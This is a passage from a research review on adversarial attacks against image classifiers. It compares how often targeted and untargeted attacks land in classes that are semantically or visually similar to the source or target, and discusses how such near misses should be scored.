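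| Attack | WordNet, most similar | WordNet, least similar | CLIP, most similar | CLIP, least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient step | 19% | 3% | 19% | 0.3% |
| Gradient estimated from outputs | 28% | 5% | 26% | 0.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 33% | 13% | 34% | 4% |
| Many steps with momentum | 98% | 98% | 98% | 92% |
| Projected gradient descent | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
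| Average | 56% | 44% | 55% | 39% |

The averages obscure a difference between the weaker and stronger attacks. For the three weaker attacks, the success rate was between 2.5 and nearly 80 times as high for a similar target as for a dissimilar one. For the two strongest, similarity made little or no difference. The single-step attack moved about 91% of the images out of their source class with either kind of WordNet target, so the choice of target mainly affected which class they landed in.

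These results are consistent with the shared-part explanation, but also with any other explanation that puts dissimilar classes further away. They don't show whether the misses landed in the target's group. Similarity also mattered little in the attacks on multimodal models, where the source and target pictures were only slightly more alike in successful attacks than in failed ones.

Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro give a sharper comparison in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020). They divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 11 groups based on WordNet, such as dogs, birds, vehicles and devices, and attacked 3,000 photographs. For each attack, they report how many images changed class and how many also left their group. The last two columns of the table show the share of class changes that stayed within the source's group, calculated from these rates, first for the attacked network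 (ResNet50) and then for a hidden one (ResNet18). A random choice of wrong class would stay in the group about 10% of the time.

| Attack on ResNet50 | Changed class | Left the group | Stayed, ResNet50 | Stayed, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many steps, untargeted | 100% | 40.5% | 60% | 59% |
| DeepFool, untargeted | 98.3% | 35.8% | 64% | 58% |
| A few pixels, untargeted | 99.0% | 39.0% | 61% | 56% |
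| Random recolouring, untargeted | 89.0% | 40.6% | 54% | 49% |
| One step, least likely target | 85.0% | 52.6% | 38% | 49% |
| Many steps, least likely target | 100% | 96.9% | 3% | 35% |

The last two rows use targeted attacks. With many steps and full access to the network, an attack aimed at the least likely class almost always moved the image out of its group. With one step, 38% of the images that changed class stayed in their group. When the researchers gave the many-step images to the hidden network, fewer changed class (17%), but the share of those that stayed in their group rose from 3% to 35%. The beagle example leads us to expect this when an attack pushes less effectively towards its target.

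The other 65% of the changed images on the hidden network left the group. The published rates don't show how many, if any, reached the target, landed near it or went somewhere unrelated, so even this experiment doesn't test the tarantula claim.

### Other explanations

Group size accounts for little of what Ozbulak and colleagues found, although they point out that large groups receive more images by chance. Canine images stayed canine 6.6 times as often as a random choice would give, and bird images stayed birds 12 times as often. The ratio was higher for small groups, at 43 for felines and 65 for arachnids.

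Visual similarity is a more serious alternative explanation to similarity of meaning. The two usually go together for animals, since two breeds of dog share ancestry and shape. But manufactured objects with similar meanings often look different, because WordNet groups them by function. Images of mechanisms landed on another mechanism only 1.6% of the time, barely above chance, but they landed in the network's top five 63.8% of the time. These images therefore often went to classes that the network ranked highly but that WordNet places in other groups. Weapons and devices show the same pattern to a lesser degree.

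A measure used by Filus and Cruz-Duarte supports the same conclusion. It ranks all the classes by how closely their weights in the attacked network resemble those of the source class, on a scale where the furthest class scores 1 and a random class would average about 0.5. Projected gradient descent reached practically every target, so its scores are effectively the scores of the targets themselves. For the targets that WordNet rated least similar to the source, the average score never exceeded 0.49. By this measure, those targets were no further from the source than random classes, so WordNet is better at identifying close relatives than at ranking distant ones.

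In the derivation, g can stand for anything the classes in a group share, including colour, texture and typical background. So although many near misses can conveniently be described as "semantically similar", semantic similarity probably doesn't cause them.

Hou and colleagues conclude that untargeted cross-entropy attacks have virtual targets, such as cat for a dog image, because these attacks move an image mainly towards the most likely wrong classes. When they trained a network to separate such pairs better, the share of dog images classified as cats under attack fell from over 40% to 30.6%. That network also resisted attacks better in general, so part of the fall may reflect fewer errors overall.

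The gradient can't be the whole reason, because the random recolouring attack in the table doesn't use gradients. It changes only the hue and saturation of the entire picture, trying random shifts up to 1,000 times until the class changes. More than half of its successes still stayed in the source's group, so the nearby classes must be easy to enter even with random changes.

Another possibility is that a few classes attract images from many different classes. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single small change that causes errors on most photographs. One such change, with a budget of 10/255, altered GoogLeNet's prediction for 78.9% of ImageNet's validation images. The researchers then drew an arrow from each class to the class that most of its images became. The arrows formed separate clusters, and within each cluster most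 of them pointed to one class. The researchers call these classes **dominant labels** and suggest that their decision regions fill a large part of image space.

A simpler reason can be seen in a linear classifier, where the same change to any image alters the logits by the same amounts. If the change raises class A's logit by 10 and no other by more than 4, A will win on every image where it trailed the top class by less than 6, even if A's decision region is not especially large. Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, report something similar in neural networks. They designed a universal change to move the network's last-layer features as far as possible from those of the original image, and found that it gathered the features of different images around one new direction.

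Dominant labels don't explain the results of Ozbulak and colleagues. If a few classes attracted most images, dogs and birds would tend to land in the same classes, but dogs stayed among dog classes and birds among bird classes. An ordinary attack also fits its change to one image, so it can use whichever class is closest to that image, while a universal change can't. The two patterns can still occur together. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) mapped the errors that a universal change caused on the smaller VOC2012 dataset. Some labels dominated, but labels from the same category, such as cat and dog, also clustered together.

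Dominant labels are harder to rule out as an explanation for images landing near the target. If the classifier labeled many images with lines drawn on them as barn spider, whatever the target, it would sometimes do so when the target was tarantula, and the resemblance between the two classes would be a coincidence. Researchers could check this by drawing lines aimed at unrelated targets and counting how often the classifier output barn spider.

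The added lines may also influence which class the image lands in. Khachaturov and colleagues photographed a paper cup, which the classifier called a beer glass with 87% probability, and computed lines to add around it. With the lines added digitally, the classifier called one version a nail (66%) and another a paintbrush (38%). Both objects are long and thin, like the lines, and neither is much like a glass. Four people then copied the first version using black tape, and the classifier called two of the copies a bucket and two a paintbrush. A bucket seems close to the source, since it is another open container, while a paintbrush resembles the added lines. With visible changes of a fixed kind, an image can therefore land near something other than its source or target, such as the added marks.

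### Whether a near miss should count

Under the definitions used so far, an attack that gets an image of a beagle classified as a barn spider or a foxhound fails if its target was tarantula, but succeeds if it was untargeted. Ozbulak and colleagues question whether the foxhound should count as a success at all. They ask whether confusing two brown breeds of dog should carry the same weight as misreading a road sign in front of a self-driving car.

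One answer is to score by group. Ma and colleagues define a **hierarchical adversarial example** as one that lands outside the source's group, so a foxhound no longer counts. The same idea can apply to targeted attacks by accepting any class in the target's group, so that a barn spider does count. The choice can change the size of the targeted gap considerably. Suppose an attack aims 100 photographs of dogs at tarantula, with these results:

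| Landing class | Images | Untargeted, by class | Untargeted, by group | Targeted, by class | Targeted, by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 | – | – | – | – |
| Another dog | 45 | success | – | – | – |
| Unrelated class | 20 | success | success | – | – |
| Another spider | 15 | success | success | – | success |
| Tarantula | 10 | success | success | success | success |
| Success rate | | 90% | 45% | 10% | 25% |

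The untargeted success rate is nine times the targeted rate when attacks are scored by class, but 1.8 times when they are scored by group. Scoring by group narrows the gap because it stops counting images that land in the source's group as untargeted successes and counts any image that lands in the target's group as a targeted success.

A group score is a fair test of a network's resistance to serious errors only if the attack was designed to move images out of their group. Shamsabadi and colleagues tested an untargeted many-step attack that changed the class of every image but moved only 40.5% out of their groups. The same method aimed at the least likely class moved out 96.9%, so the first figure understates what an attacker could achieve. They also designed an attack that lowers the logits of the whole source group, and it moved practically every image out of its group on the network it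 attacked. Ma and colleagues recommend running a targeted attack on each class outside the source's group in turn.

Grouping classes also requires boundaries, and moving one slightly can turn a failure into a success. Graded scores avoid this. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, a 2025 paper, defines three distances between classes. The first compares the pixels of their training images, the second uses DreamSim, a model fitted to people's judgements of visual similarity, and the third uses WordNet. The paper describes pixel distances as inadequate for comparing images of different classes, and leaves open whether DreamSim reflects the WordNet hierarchy. Many near misses seem to depend on visual similarity, so a score based on WordNet alone would fail to capture some of them, particularly among manufactured objects.

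The appropriate score depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker trying to trigger a filter that blocks all pictures of spiders gains as much from a barn spider as from a tarantula, but one trying to unlock a phone with another person's face gains nothing from being mistaken for that person's cousin. For research on how hard targeted attacks are, requiring the exact class has the advantage that nobody can adjust the rule afterwards. With 1,000 classes, almost any landing class resembles the target in some respect, so a looser rule is convincing only if the researchers choose the groups of similar classes before the attack and report how often a random class would have satisfied the rule.
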